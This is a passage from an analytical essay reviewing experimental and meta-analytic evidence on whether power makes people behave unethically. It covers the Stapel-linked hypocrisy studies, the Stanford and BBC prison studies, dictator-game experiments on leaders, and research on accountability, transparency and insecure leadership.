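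Most of the p-values are also close to the 0.05 threshold. In the high-power groups, the differences between the two kinds of rating had p-values of 0.02 for speeding, 0.03 for tax and 0.06 for the bicycle. In the speeding experiment, the test of whether power changed that difference (the interaction) had a p-value of 0.068. Three different ways of inducing power gave the same pattern, which supports the finding. But if the effect were as large as these small studies suggest, bigger samples could easily have confirmed it.

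Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. In this design, the degrees of freedom for a test should equal the number of participants minus four, one for each group average. That makes 84 for the 88 students in the tax experiment and 38 for the 42 in the bicycle experiment, but the paper reports 68 and 70 for the main tests. The bicycle figure is probably a misprint, since the p-value and effect size reported with it fit 38. In the tax experiment, the reported effect size fits 68 better than 84. The researchers may have left 16 students out of that test without mentioning it, or calculated the effect size using the wrong degrees of freedom.

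### What investigators found about Stapel

Errors like these are common and usually innocent, but Stapel's record makes them harder to ignore. In August 2011, three young researchers he supervised told their head of department about irregularities in his published data. According to Callaway's *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist*, Stapel would plan an experiment with a colleague or student, offer to collect the data through contacts at other institutions, and return some weeks later with a file he had made up.

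*Flawed science* (Levelt, Drenth and Noort, eds., 2012) is the final report of three committees, one for each university where he had worked. Levelt, who chaired the Tilburg committee, later wrote in a letter that the committees had examined 137 publications, found 55 to be fraudulent, and found serious evidence of fraud in another 10.

The Tilburg committee, or Commissie Levelt, examined *Power Increases Hypocrisy* and did not mark it as a paper in which it had determined fraud. Nor did it mark five other papers on power that Lammers and Stapel wrote together or with other colleagues. Lammers later wrote that the committee had cleared his work on power, but the committee had said only that it could not establish fraud. It treated fraud as proven only where no reasonable doubt remained, and it had data for only 38 of the 46 experimental articles it assessed.

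There are better reasons to think the data are real. According to Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011), Lammers wrote on his university page that he had collected the data reported there himself or overseen their collection. He later added that Stapel had collected none of the data on power. This is his own account, but it matters because Stapel usually cheated by supplying the data. The committee did find fraud in a paper by the two men on racial bias in legal decisions, for which Stapel claimed to have gathered the data from judges.

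The results don't look much like the ones Stapel fabricated either. The Commissie Levelt found that his fake studies often had very large effects and very little random variation. In several of his publications, the factors under study accounted for 85% or even 95% of the variation in people's answers, while the main effects in the first four hypocrisy experiments accounted for about 9% to 18%. Someone inventing data would also have little reason to invent a p-value of 0.068. The committee listed wrong degrees of freedom as one sign of irregularity, but when it compared research materials with published papers, it found that most discrepancies had a good explanation or came from carelessness.

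The journal's page for *Power Increases Hypocrisy* has no retraction notice, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The data are probably genuine but far too few to settle whether power makes people cheat.

### Drivers of expensive cars

In a field study published in 2012, Paul Piff, Dacher Keltner and colleagues had observers at a Californian crossroads grade cars by make, age and appearance. Drivers of higher-grade cars cut off other vehicles more often. In a second field study, they more often failed to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. The researchers concluded that people of higher social class behave less ethically, and the finding became famous as evidence about the rich.

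Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023) repeated both field studies in *Social status and unethical behavior* and did not reproduce the result. Even if they had, it could be explained without any difference in character. A fixed traffic fine hurts a rich driver less than a poor one, and that alone could make rich drivers more careless.

Research on generosity points slightly the other way. Junhui Wu and colleagues pooled 471 studies from 60 societies, with more than 2.3 million participants, to test whether social class is linked to prosocial behaviour (helping, sharing and cooperating). Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher class acted more prosocially, but the overall correlation was only 0.065, which accounts for less than half of 1% of the variation between people. The correlation was larger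 when helping took real time or money (0.079) than when people only stated an intention (0.039), so the result doesn't come only from richer people saying they are generous. Many of the studies were observational, so they can't show that class causes generosity.

Wealth and social class are not the same as power. A lottery winner may control nobody else's life, while a prison officer on a modest wage decides when prisoners can leave their cells. Money can buy power, and powerful people often get rich, but an observer at a crossroads can't tell whether the driver of an expensive car has any power. The driving studies therefore offer little support for Acton's claim, and their failure to replicate does little to weaken it.

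### Pooling the studies of power itself

*Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) is one of two meta-analyses from that year that address power more directly. It pooled 132 samples and found that more power was associated with more unethical behaviour and higher status with less, which fits Blader and Chen's finding about fairness.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from experiments that temporarily gave participants power or made them feel powerful, with 14,871 people in total. On average, power had no effect on prosocial behaviour. Experiments that assigned roles or resources averaged -0.10 in units close to Cohen's *d*, which was not significantly different from the average of -0.03 in those that used recall.

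The two results are compatible because helping less and cheating more are different behaviours. A mayor who steers a contract to a cousin may also pay for a neighbour's operation. Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis similarly found a clearer link between power and harmful conduct than between power and less helping.

Selection could also explain part of the difference, because studies of managers already in their posts do not rule it out, while the experiments that Zhu and colleagues pooled do.

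Publication bias is another possibility. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) found a lot of it in 286 test results from 99 articles on lying and cheating, though most of the tests had nothing to do with power. All the articles used at least one of four common tasks, including dice rolls like those in Experiment 1. About 69% of the results were significant. Bartoš then applied z-curve, a method that uses the spread of the significant results to estimate how many tests researchers ran in total. If studies are large enough to detect real effects, many of their results should fall far beyond the significance threshold, but these results clustered just past it.

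From this pattern, Bartoš estimated that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run were significant. He expected exact repeats of the significant studies to succeed about 38% of the time, with a range from 26% to 49%. At worst, 59% of the significant findings could be false positives, although that figure is very uncertain. Bartoš coded all the articles himself, but replacing a quarter of the results with simulated ones from well-run studies did not meaningfully change his conclusions. The articles all date from before 2019, so newer work may be better.

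Bartoš also looked for articles whose results were too similar. Even when an effect is real, chance should make results vary between experiments, but in 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result, they varied suspiciously little. The main results of the five hypocrisy experiments are also closer together than they would be in about 95% of unbiased sets of five. This alone proves little, since about one in twenty unbiased papers would have results just as close together.

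If similar selection affects studies of power and cheating, Zhang and Wei's average is probably too high, because most researchers in that field expected power to increase misconduct. Researchers who study power and helping have had reasons to predict an effect in either direction, so selective publication might bias Zhu and colleagues' average less. Zhu and colleagues also included 36 effects from unpublished work, which did not differ significantly from the published ones.

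Their meta-analysis also contains errors. In at least 18 rows of its table of studies, the effect is negative but the confidence interval lies entirely above zero, which is impossible. The researchers may have reversed some signs so that a minus always meant less helping, and forgotten to reverse the intervals. That would not affect the averages. But if some of the signs are wrong, the average of zero may be wrong too.

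### Helping when others can see

The average also combines very different results for public and private behaviour. Power increased prosocial behaviour by 0.75 when other people could see what participants did. When nobody could see, the estimate was -0.37, although its interval just included zero. Concern for reputation would explain this difference well. If that is the reason, power makes people more willing to do good only when others can see it, and incentives matter more than any change in character.

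The public figure, 0.75, depends on only ten effects, and four of them may come from two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice. A thesis and a published article each contribute two experiments, with matching numbers of participants and proportions of women. These four effects include the three largest. The other six are all positive, between 0.45 and 1.04, so the overall effect is probably positive even if 0.75 is too high. In private, 11 of the 13 effects were negative.

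The studies of social class show a weaker version of the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power increased helping more than status did, although the helping did nothing for the helper's own status. If that result holds up, reputation can't be the whole explanation.

### Does power strengthen morality?

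The 2020 review *Power and moral thinking* argues that feeling powerful amplifies moral thought rather than corrupting it. On this view, powerful people deliberate more about moral questions, combine feeling and reasoning more, and stick more firmly to principles and rules. For example, an official who feels secure might refuse a friend a favour that the rules forbid, where a nervous junior would give in. The three tendencies can favour different verdicts, so power need not lead everyone to the same one.

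This usefully corrects the idea that feeling powerful simply switches off conscience. But the review is about how people think, and people can reason carefully about duties they then neglect. Firm principles don't always prevent abuse, either. The popes Acton condemned persecuted heretics on principle, and a ruler with more doubts might have burned fewer people.

The review and the hypocrisy experiments also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, people who feel powerful apply moral rules more strictly, at least to others. The disagreement is over whether they also apply those rules to themselves. The hypocrisy experiments' only evidence from actual behavior is a dice task with about 30 students.

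## Experiments that gave people real power over others

Misreporting a private dice roll harms nobody in particular, and remembering a position of power gives a student no control over anyone. Sturm and Antonakis urged researchers to give participants real power instead, with real money at stake and a conflict between the holder's gain and the common good. Psychologists had tried something similar decades earlier, but the best-known attempts fall well short of that standard.

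### Managers who could fire people

For his 1972 paper *Does Power Corrupt?*, the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers in a simulated company. Half of the students could raise or cut workers' pay, transfer them, or fire them. The other half could only persuade them. The students never met the workers, whom Kipnis had invented, so the students' power was imaginary, although they believed it was real. Kipnis had also fixed the workers' output in advance, so if the two groups rated the workers differently, the workers' performance couldn't be the reason.

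*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that managers with formal powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion alone in only 32 of those attempts (16%). Managers without formal powers used persuasion every time, but they had no alternative, so the comparison isn't very informative.

Managers with formal powers rated their workers lower than managers without such powers did, and the more often they had tried to influence the workers, the lower they rated them. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' effort to the workers' own motivation, while managers with powers more often attributed it to something external, such as pay. Only 35% of managers with powers wanted to meet their workers over coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the others. Each group had 14 managers, so those percentages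 represent 5 and 11 people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

Kipnis called such changes the metamorphic effects of power. Festa (1991) explains the reasoning in *Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes*. A manager who threatens to dock a worker's pay, and then sees the worker do more, will tend to credit the threat. The manager then sees the worker as someone who makes an effort only under pressure, and thinks less of them. This would be a change effect, and it requires no bad motives. Kipnis thought it could also make powerful people reluctant to share power, because they come to believe that their subordinates can't take part in decisions.

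Later tests have given this idea little support. Festa had 131 leaders each direct two real subordinates on a problem-solving task, and told some leaders to be autocratic and others to be democratic. The two kinds of leader did not differ significantly in how they rated their subordinates or themselves. Leaders did think better of everyone in their group when Festa gave them a made-up score showing that the group had done well. But a leader who is bossy because an experimenter asked for it has little reason to conclude anything about the people taking the orders, so the result doesn't rule out Kipnis's claim about managers who can hand out raises and dismissals.

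MacLellan repeated Kipnis's experiment with only seven students, who supervised by e-mail two invented workers who were supposedly solving sudoku puzzles. He reported that the four students with formal powers used them in just one of 16 attempts, and suggested that management norms had changed since 1972. But he counted only threats of punishment. All four also offered a two-dollar raise for better work, and raises were among the powers he had given them. Counting the raises would remove much of the contrast with Kipnis. Three of the seven students also said they doubted that the workers existed.

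### The Stanford and BBC prisons

In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, turned part of a basement into a mock prison. He and his colleagues chose healthy male students and assigned them at random to be guards or prisoners. They planned to run the prison for two weeks but stopped after six days. By then guards had forced prisoners to do push-ups, refused to let them use the toilet and made them sleep on concrete.

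Zimbardo originally reported that nobody had told the guards to be cruel and that the role alone had made ordinary young men abusive. Yet even in his account, only about a third of the guards were cruel, while others were strict but fair or did the prisoners small favours. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, by 2007 Zimbardo was using the experiment to explain corporate fraud, military torture and genocide.

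For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Le Texier (2019) went through the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 of the participants. He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners. The guards had not been told that they were subjects too, so they could think they were helping to run a study of prisoners. Zimbardo had also borrowed much of the design from a mock prison that some of his students had staged three months earlier.

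Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* draws on audio tapes from the same archive and concludes that the experimenters used psychological tactics on the guards, and that the role alone did not make them cruel. In one recording, the student acting as warden presses a reluctant guard to be tougher. Another guard told the reporter Ben Blum that he had treated the job as "a kind of an improv exercise" and done what he believed the researchers wanted (interview quoted on downes.ca).

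Selection may also have played a part, because all the guards and prisoners had answered an advertisement for a study of prison life. The 2007 comparison Klaas describes used a similar advertisement.

In December 2001 the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam ran another mock prison study, which the BBC filmed, and gave the guards no instructions to be harsh. They assigned 15 men to be guards or prisoners. The guards had better food and quarters and could reward and punish prisoners, but several were uneasy about using their authority, and they never agreed on how to use it. Prisoners could at first be promoted to guard. After the experimenters ended promotions, the prisoners united against the guards. On the sixth day they broke out of their cells, and the guards' rule collapsed. Guards and prisoners then set up a self-governing commune, but it could not deal with members who broke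 its rules. Some of the men began planning a much harsher regime with themselves as guards, and the researchers ended the study early.

Reicher and Haslam concluded that people abuse power when they identify with a group whose purpose seems to call for it, and that they do not automatically take on a powerful role. Zimbardo objected that men who know they are on television will behave differently. This is a fair objection, because the audience made the guards more accountable than most prison officers are.

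Neither experiment had a comparison group, and each followed a single group of men who influenced one another, so each is closer to one observation than to 15 or 24. The Stanford experiment is still evidence that some young men will mistreat others for days when people in authority encourage it. That mainly concerns obedience, and the guards were, if anything, accountable to experimenters who wanted them to be harsh. The BBC study can serve as a counterexample, since its guards had control over other people and mostly hesitated to use it.

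### Dividing real money

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) came much closer to the standard that Sturm and Antonakis had set. John Antonakis worked on both papers. The experiments used versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the others have to accept the decision.

The first experiment had 478 participants from a Swiss business school. Of these, 162 were randomly chosen as leaders and the rest were followers, who sat in the same room but did not know which leader was theirs. Each leader had either one or three followers and either three or four options to choose from. Bendahan and colleagues treated having more followers and having more options as two forms of greater power. Each leader made one decision involving points worth $5.60 per hundred.

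| Leader's choice | Leader receives | One follower receives | Or each of three receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (only with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The researchers called the last two choices antisocial and very antisocial, but the leaders saw only option numbers and payoffs. Compared with the default, the selfish choice gave the leader an extra $2.80 and cost the followers $3.36 in total. The very selfish choice gave the leader an extra $8.40 and cost the followers $10.08. If the leader had only one follower, that choice left the follower with 56 cents. With both choices, the followers lost $1.20 for each extra dollar the leader gained, so the group as a whole ended up poorer.

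Of leaders with one follower and three options, 39% made a selfish choice. Adding two followers raised the share to 61%, and adding the fourth option instead raised it to 59%. With both, it was 78%. (These are estimates from a statistical model that also allowed for age, sex and session.)

This design avoids two faults of most power research. Leaders didn't know that other leaders had more or less power, so they could hardly guess the hypothesis and act to confirm it. Even the least powerful leader had complete control over somebody else's pay, so the timidity of powerless people can't explain the difference.

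It is less clear why the extra power mattered. In a simple model by Bendahan and colleagues, a leader starts with *L*, takes an amount *x*, and earns *l* for each unit taken. Social norms allow the leader to take up to *n*, and each unit beyond that also causes discomfort *c*, which depends on the leader's power, *p*. The leader's satisfaction is then *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*)(*x* − *n*), and taking more increases it whenever *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). They assume that *c* falls as power rises, which means that power changes the leader by making it less uncomfortable to break the norm.

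But leaders whose feelings stayed the same could have produced these results. One leader might feel bad about any selfish choice and value avoiding that feeling at 100 points. This leader would refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, so adding the fourth option would lead to a selfish choice without changing the leader's feelings. Another leader might be unwilling to take more than 40 points from any one person. This leader would refuse the selfish choice with one follower, because it takes 60 points from that person, but accept it with three, because it takes only 20 from each.

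Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with spreading the harm, but reply that real leaders are in the same position, since officials who raid public funds take very little from each taxpayer. That's true, and it makes the experiment more realistic. It also means the experiment may have measured how people respond to larger rewards and less visible victims, rather than a change in their character.

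### What leaders said was right and what they did

In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders over 15 decisions. Before revealing who would lead, the researchers asked all 270 participants what a responsible leader should do. 81% chose the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the selfish option. The researchers then announced this result to everyone, so every leader knew the norm.

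Leaders made five decisions in each of three stages, with 100 points now worth $2. All leaders started with one follower. They could keep 100 points and give the follower 70 (the default), split the money at 90 each, or keep 150 and leave the follower 10. In the second stage, 72 leaders picked at random got two more followers, and the selfish choice now left each follower 50. In the third stage, these leaders could also keep 250 points and leave each follower 10. A leader who did that in all five rounds earned $15 more than under the default, while each of the three followers lost $6. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and the original three options throughout.

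| Leaders' estimated chance of choosing selfishly | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all five rounds, leaders who gained power | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| In all five rounds, leaders whose power stayed the same | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| In no round, leaders who gained power | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| In no round, leaders whose power stayed the same | 50% | 51% | 49% |

Most of the change came in the third stage, when the very selfish option appeared. The rise after the extra followers arrived was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

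Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among those who had said so, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never chose the option in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. This is better evidence of hypocrisy than the dice experiment by Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, because here the same people stated a rule and then broke it.

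Hypocrisy was common even without any increase in power. More than half of the leaders with a single follower broke their own rule at least once. Extra power led more leaders to break their rule, and to do so more often. Of the leaders who gained power, 52% chose selfishly at least half the time, compared with 20% of the others.

### Testosterone and honesty

The researchers had given participants a personality questionnaire seven weeks before the game and collected saliva four weeks later to measure testosterone. They expected power to affect people with high testosterone more, because earlier studies had linked the hormone to sensitivity to rewards and to weaker empathy.

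The results fit this prediction. Gaining power increased the growth in selfish choices among all leaders, but this effect was more than twice as large for leaders one standard deviation above the average testosterone level as for those one standard deviation below it (1.91 against 0.81 on the model's scale). Mead (2018) built on this finding to argue that power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, mainly by making them feel more entitled.

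I would be cautious about the hormone, since nobody assigned it at random.

On average, the men in the sample had more than five times as much testosterone as the women, so comparing high levels with low ones largely means comparing men with women. Bendahan and colleagues controlled for sex and found no sign that the effects differed between men and women, but with only 168 leaders they could easily have missed such a difference.

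The honesty result is more relevant to choosing leaders. People who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, as did people who had cooperated in an earlier game. Yet honest leaders who gained power became more selfish at about the same rate as the others. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power".

That is right about the rate of change but could mislead someone who is hiring. Honest leaders were less selfish at the start, and the correlation between honesty and selfish choices was still -0.22 in the last stage, compared with -0.30 in the first. Choosing honest people would still have reduced the harm, though by less than their early conduct suggested. The test of whether honesty protects people was also imprecise, so it might protect them a little.

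### A second team's results

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the first of these experiments at another European university, using the same points but paying €5 per hundred. After learning their role and before dividing the money, the 149 leaders in the analysis answered questions about three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The researchers used a standard test to score how much weight the leaders gave to principles such as justice and the common good, rather than to self-interest, approval or existing rules.

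The counts that Giurge and colleagues report make it possible to compare the share of selfish choices in the two experiments.

| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

The extra option again had a large effect, raising the share of selfish choices from 25% to 51%, but the extra followers had no effect. Together with the weak result for followers in the second Swiss experiment, this suggests that controlling more people matters less than having a more tempting way to exploit them.

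Giurge and colleagues measured selfishness on a four-point scale, and the extra option raised the average by 0.61 points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The scale is poor because it ranks the equal split as more selfish than the default, and only leaders with four options could get the highest score. The simple shares avoid both problems. The effect of options may still be fragile, because it stopped being significant in most of their models when they put back leaders from sessions too small to guarantee anonymity. Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders behave better when they might be able to tell who their followers are.

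The number of followers did affect moral reasoning. Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower on principled reasoning than leaders with one (Cohen's *d* of about 0.5), in a sample with an average of 39 and a standard deviation of 13.5. Larger rewards can't explain the difference, because the dilemmas had nothing to do with the leaders' power or pay. This result is therefore the closest any of these experiments comes to a change effect.

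Giurge and colleagues also propose that having more followers makes leaders choose more selfishly by weakening their moral reasoning. The evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a model they chose after seeing that their planned one fitted badly, and leaders with more followers did not choose more selfishly. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems about right.

### An hour of power over strangers

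Chance decided who got more power in the money experiments, so they provide good evidence that giving people more discretion over strangers' pay causes more of them to exploit it. In both teams' one-decision experiments, the extra option raised the share of selfish choices by about 20 percentage points or more. The effect could differ in size outside business schools. Kipnis, Bendahan and Giurge all relied on business students, and MacLellan describes research in which nurses contributed more to a shared pot than business and economics students did.

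To find out whether power had changed the leaders, an experimenter could take away the extra followers and options and see whether the leaders stayed selfish. Bendahan and colleagues suggest another test, in which a leader keeps making the same decision about the same follower while gaining power over other people. If the leader started treating that follower worse, the reason could not be a larger reward or harm spread across more people.

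In their second experiment, the leaders whose power stayed the same had complete control over another person's pay for all 15 rounds, and were no more selfish at the end than at the beginning. This suggests that holding power did not by itself make people worse during a session. Years in office still could, through processes that a session leaves out. For example, a minister gets used to flattery, forms opinions of subordinates, and may have to commit a second offence to hide the first.

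The followers in these games could not complain, resign or find out who had taken their money, and the leaders ran no risk of punishment, whereas most officeholders run at least some. Hoeft and Mill have since varied transparency in a related experiment. The leaders also got their positions by chance. Real leaders usually have to want power and compete for it, and these experiments can't show which students would have done so.

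## Legitimacy, accountability and secure tenure

Few people hold power under the same conditions as the leaders in the money experiments. A mayor, for example, has usually won an election, answers to a council and a local newspaper, and may be out of office in four years. Psychologists and economists have varied these conditions to see which make powerful people behave worse.

### Feeling entitled to power

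Legitimacy is the belief that power is deserved or rightly obtained. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky expected it to make hypocrisy worse, although people usually think of it as a safeguard. They thought that powerful people bend rules for themselves because they feel entitled to, so they predicted that those who doubt they deserve their power would not.

In the last of their five experiments, 105 Dutch students wrote about a time when they had power or lacked it. Half of each group described a position they felt they deserved, and the other half one they felt they didn't. They then rated how acceptable it would be for themselves, or for someone else, to keep the stolen bicycle from the earlier experiment.

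| Position the students recalled | Own offence | Someone else's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved power | 6.90 | 5.09 | 1.81 |
| Undeserved power | 3.87 | 6.00 | -2.13 |
| Deserved lack of power | 4.38 | 4.69 | -0.31 |
| Undeserved lack of power | 4.29 | 5.07 | -0.79 |

Students who recalled having power they deserved judged themselves more leniently than they judged others, while those who recalled having undeserved power judged themselves more harshly. If this finding is right, an election victory, a record of merit or a good cause reassures the public about a leader but also gives the leader reasons to feel entitled. A headteacher who knows she earned the job might be more willing than a temporary stand-in to use the school minibus for a family holiday.

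The experiment is too weak to establish this, with only about 13 students for each combination of power, legitimacy and target. The hypocrisy among students who recalled deserved power missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.06), though the reversal among those who recalled undeserved power was clearer (p = 0.01). The hypocrisy also had a different source than in the earlier bicycle experiment, where powerful students judged others much more harshly than powerless students did. Here, students with deserved power judged others slightly more leniently than their powerless counterparts did, so their hypocrisy came entirely from leniency towards themselves.

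Guilt is another possible explanation. Someone asked to recall having undeserved power may remember something they feel guilty about, such as bullying a younger brother, and that guilt could make them strict with themselves whatever they believe about entitlement.

Some independent support comes from work by De Cremer and van Dijk, cited in Hoeft and Mill's *Abuse of power* (2024), in which perceived legitimacy increased selfish behaviour. But people can also abuse power they don't think they earned. The leaders in the money experiments knew they had been chosen by chance, and many still exploited their followers.

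### Having to explain oneself

Accountability in Bovens's sense includes possible consequences, but having to explain a decision might restrain people even when nobody can punish them. Diana Rus tested this with 82 business students in *The Dark Side of Leadership* (2009). Each student led three fictitious subordinates over a computer network. Leaders with more power could use their evaluations to fire or reprimand subordinates, while the others could only give feedback.

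The leaders then divided 420 points between themselves and their subordinates. Each point was a ticket in a lottery for €50 prizes. Before the division, half of the leaders learned that the experimenter would later interview them in detail about their reasons. Rus told these leaders that the actual division was of no interest, so a greedy leader risked only an awkward interview.

Leaders with more power kept 149 points on average if they expected no interview and 121 if they expected one. Leaders with less power kept about 124 in both cases. The prospect of an interview removed the whole effect of extra power, but leaders still kept more than an equal share, which would have been 105 points.

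The 28-point difference is large (Cohen's *d* of about 0.9) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44. The instructions also asked the accountable leaders to keep in mind their reasons for dividing the points as they did. Thinking about those reasons might have made them fairer even without an interview, or they might have guessed that the researchers were studying greed.

Rus also asked 166 British managers how powerful and how accountable they felt, and how often in the past year they had acted in self-serving ways, such as shifting blame onto a subordinate. Managers who felt more powerful did not report more self-serving behaviour overall (correlation 0.02). But among managers with a strong sense of power, those who felt more accountable reported less of it. Feeling accountable was almost unrelated to self-serving behaviour among managers with a weak sense of power. Conscientious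 managers may both feel more accountable and act less selfishly, so the survey can't show that accountability changed anyone's behaviour. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reported the same pattern across three studies.

Rus warns against holding leaders to account only for results. A warehouse manager whose bonus depends on the number of parcels shipped has a reason to cut toilet breaks, and superiors who look only at that number will not find out. Rus recommends that organisations also ask leaders how they reached their decisions.

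### A punisher whom nobody can punish

Hoeft and Mill studied people who enforce a rule they can break themselves. They put 384 participants into groups of four to play a public-goods game. In each of 30 rounds, every player received 20 tokens, worth 30 cents each, and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every member of the group, so everyone gained if all contributed, but each player earned more by keeping their own tokens.

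A player who contributed *c* tokens therefore earned 20 − *c* + 0.5*C*, where *C* is the group's total contribution. Each contributed token produced two tokens for the group but returned only half a token to the contributor. If all four players contributed everything, each earned 40. If one player kept everything and the other three contributed everything, that player earned 50 and the others earned 30 each.

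In each group, one player chosen at random was also the punisher for all 30 rounds. After seeing the contributions, the punisher could remove tokens from the other players. This cost the punisher nothing, and nobody received the removed tokens. Some punishers could remove up to 30 tokens per round and others up to 120.

Thirty tokens were enough to enforce the rule, because the punisher could take 10 from each of the other three players, cancelling the 10 that a player gained by contributing nothing instead of everything. A punisher with 120 tokens could leave all three with nothing. The extra power made the punisher more frightening but added little to what the punisher could earn. The design therefore avoids a weakness of the money experiments, where leaders with more power also had more to gain from selfishness.

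Hoeft and Mill also varied transparency. In half of the groups, players saw only the total in the pot. In the other half, they saw what each person had contributed, including the punisher, but they still couldn't punish the punisher.

Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher fined someone who had contributed more than the punisher had. They measured the extent of the abuse by subtracting the punisher's contribution from the highest contribution among the people the punisher fined. A punisher who gave 5 tokens and fined someone for giving 18 would score 13.

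| Punisher's power | Others saw the punisher's contribution | Average abuse, in tokens | Rounds with abuse, among punishers who ever abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | No | 7.24 | 61% |
| 30 tokens | Yes | 5.76 | 53% |
| 120 tokens | No | 8.54 | 77% |
| 120 tokens | Yes | 4.03 | 45% |

Of the 96 punishers, 83% abused their power at least once. They contributed 9.4 tokens per round on average, while the people they policed contributed 16.2. Hoeft and Mill report that people in a related study, including punishers, considered this behaviour inappropriate, which suggests they didn't see contributing less as fair compensation for policing. The other players still earned about 33 tokens per round before fines, compared with the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed, so a group may be better off with a hypocritical enforcer than with none.

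In Hoeft and Mill's experiment, transparency reduced abuse by about 3 tokens on average across both levels of power. Abuse averaged 6.3 tokens among punishers with more power and 6.5 among those with less, so extra power made no overall difference. Hoeft and Mill draw a more complicated conclusion, that more power led to more abuse over time and that transparency reduced abuse only among punishers with more power. The reduction was 4.5 tokens among those punishers and 1.5 among the others, but with 24 punishers in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

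The case that power increased abuse depends on the trend in groups without transparency. In those groups, abuse grew by about 0.17 tokens per round among punishers with more power and 0.07 among those with less. Punishers' own contributions barely changed, so abuse grew mainly because they demanded more from everyone else. Hoeft and Mill's statistical model lets punishers start at different levels of abuse but assumes that abuse changes at the same rate for all punishers in the same condition. If some became abusive quickly and others never did, the model overstates the certainty of the difference in growth.

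Visibility may not always help. Hoeft and Mill describe a similar game by Khadjavi and colleagues in which an official embezzled more when everyone could see what all the groups had done, but in that version the official also learned more about other people. Unlike audits of mayors, neither Rus's interview nor Hoeft and Mill's transparency threatened anyone with a penalty.

### Fear of losing power

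Maner and Case (2016) argue in *Dominance and Prestige* that insecure power may be more dangerous than the absolute power that Acton thought corrupts most, because leaders who could lose their position have a reason to defend it at the group's expense. Insecure power is also more common. The psychologist Jennifer Jordan observed in a commentary for Social Science Space (2012) that people in politics and business rarely have absolute power, and gave the example of a front-runner in a primary election.

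The evidence on risk-taking is mixed. Maner and Case describe two experiments that Maner and other colleagues published in 2007. In one, participants could bet some or all of the $5 they had earned on their performance in a task, and would triple their stake if they did well. Being made leader increased betting among people with little desire for power or admiration and reduced it among people with a strong desire for them. In the other experiment, leaders with a strong desire for high rank became especially cautious when they could lose their position. When their position was safe, leaders took more risks whatever their motives.

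Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011), in *Something to lose and nothing to gain*, instead found that powerful people took more risks when their position was unstable, while powerless people took more risks when theirs was stable. These results are compatible with Maner's if most of Jordan's participants had little desire for power, but that is only a guess. So it isn't clear whether insecurity generally makes leaders reckless or cautious.

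The results on how leaders treat talented subordinates are more consistent. In these experiments, participants believed they were leading a small group and could give or withhold rewards. Some learned that the roles might change during the session, and others that their position was safe. In a control condition, everyone had equal authority. Questionnaires measured dominance motivation (the desire for authority and control) and prestige motivation (the desire for respect and admiration). The experimenter then let slip that one member was especially good at the group's task.

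Maner and Mead (2010), in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, found that leaders with high dominance motivation undermined their own groups when their position was insecure. In one experiment, these leaders had the skilled member time the others with a stopwatch instead of helping to build a puzzle. In other experiments, they chose to exclude the skilled member instead of an inept one, and kept useful clues from the group.

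Mead and Maner (2012), in *On keeping your enemies close*, found that such leaders also tried to stay near a skilled subordinate. In one experiment, leaders put their chair about 5 inches from the subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches in the control condition. Case and Maner later found that such leaders limited a skilled member's messages to colleagues and gave a talented literature student a difficult maths task.

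In Maner and Mead's experiments, most leaders acted in their group's interest, but those who liked control harmed the group when a talented subordinate threatened their position. They did not do this when their position was safe. They also stopped when the group was competing against a rival group, presumably because they then needed their best people. Leaders who mainly wanted respect did not sabotage their group at all. This looks like an incentive effect that depends on character, and nothing suggests that power had given the leaders their taste for control.

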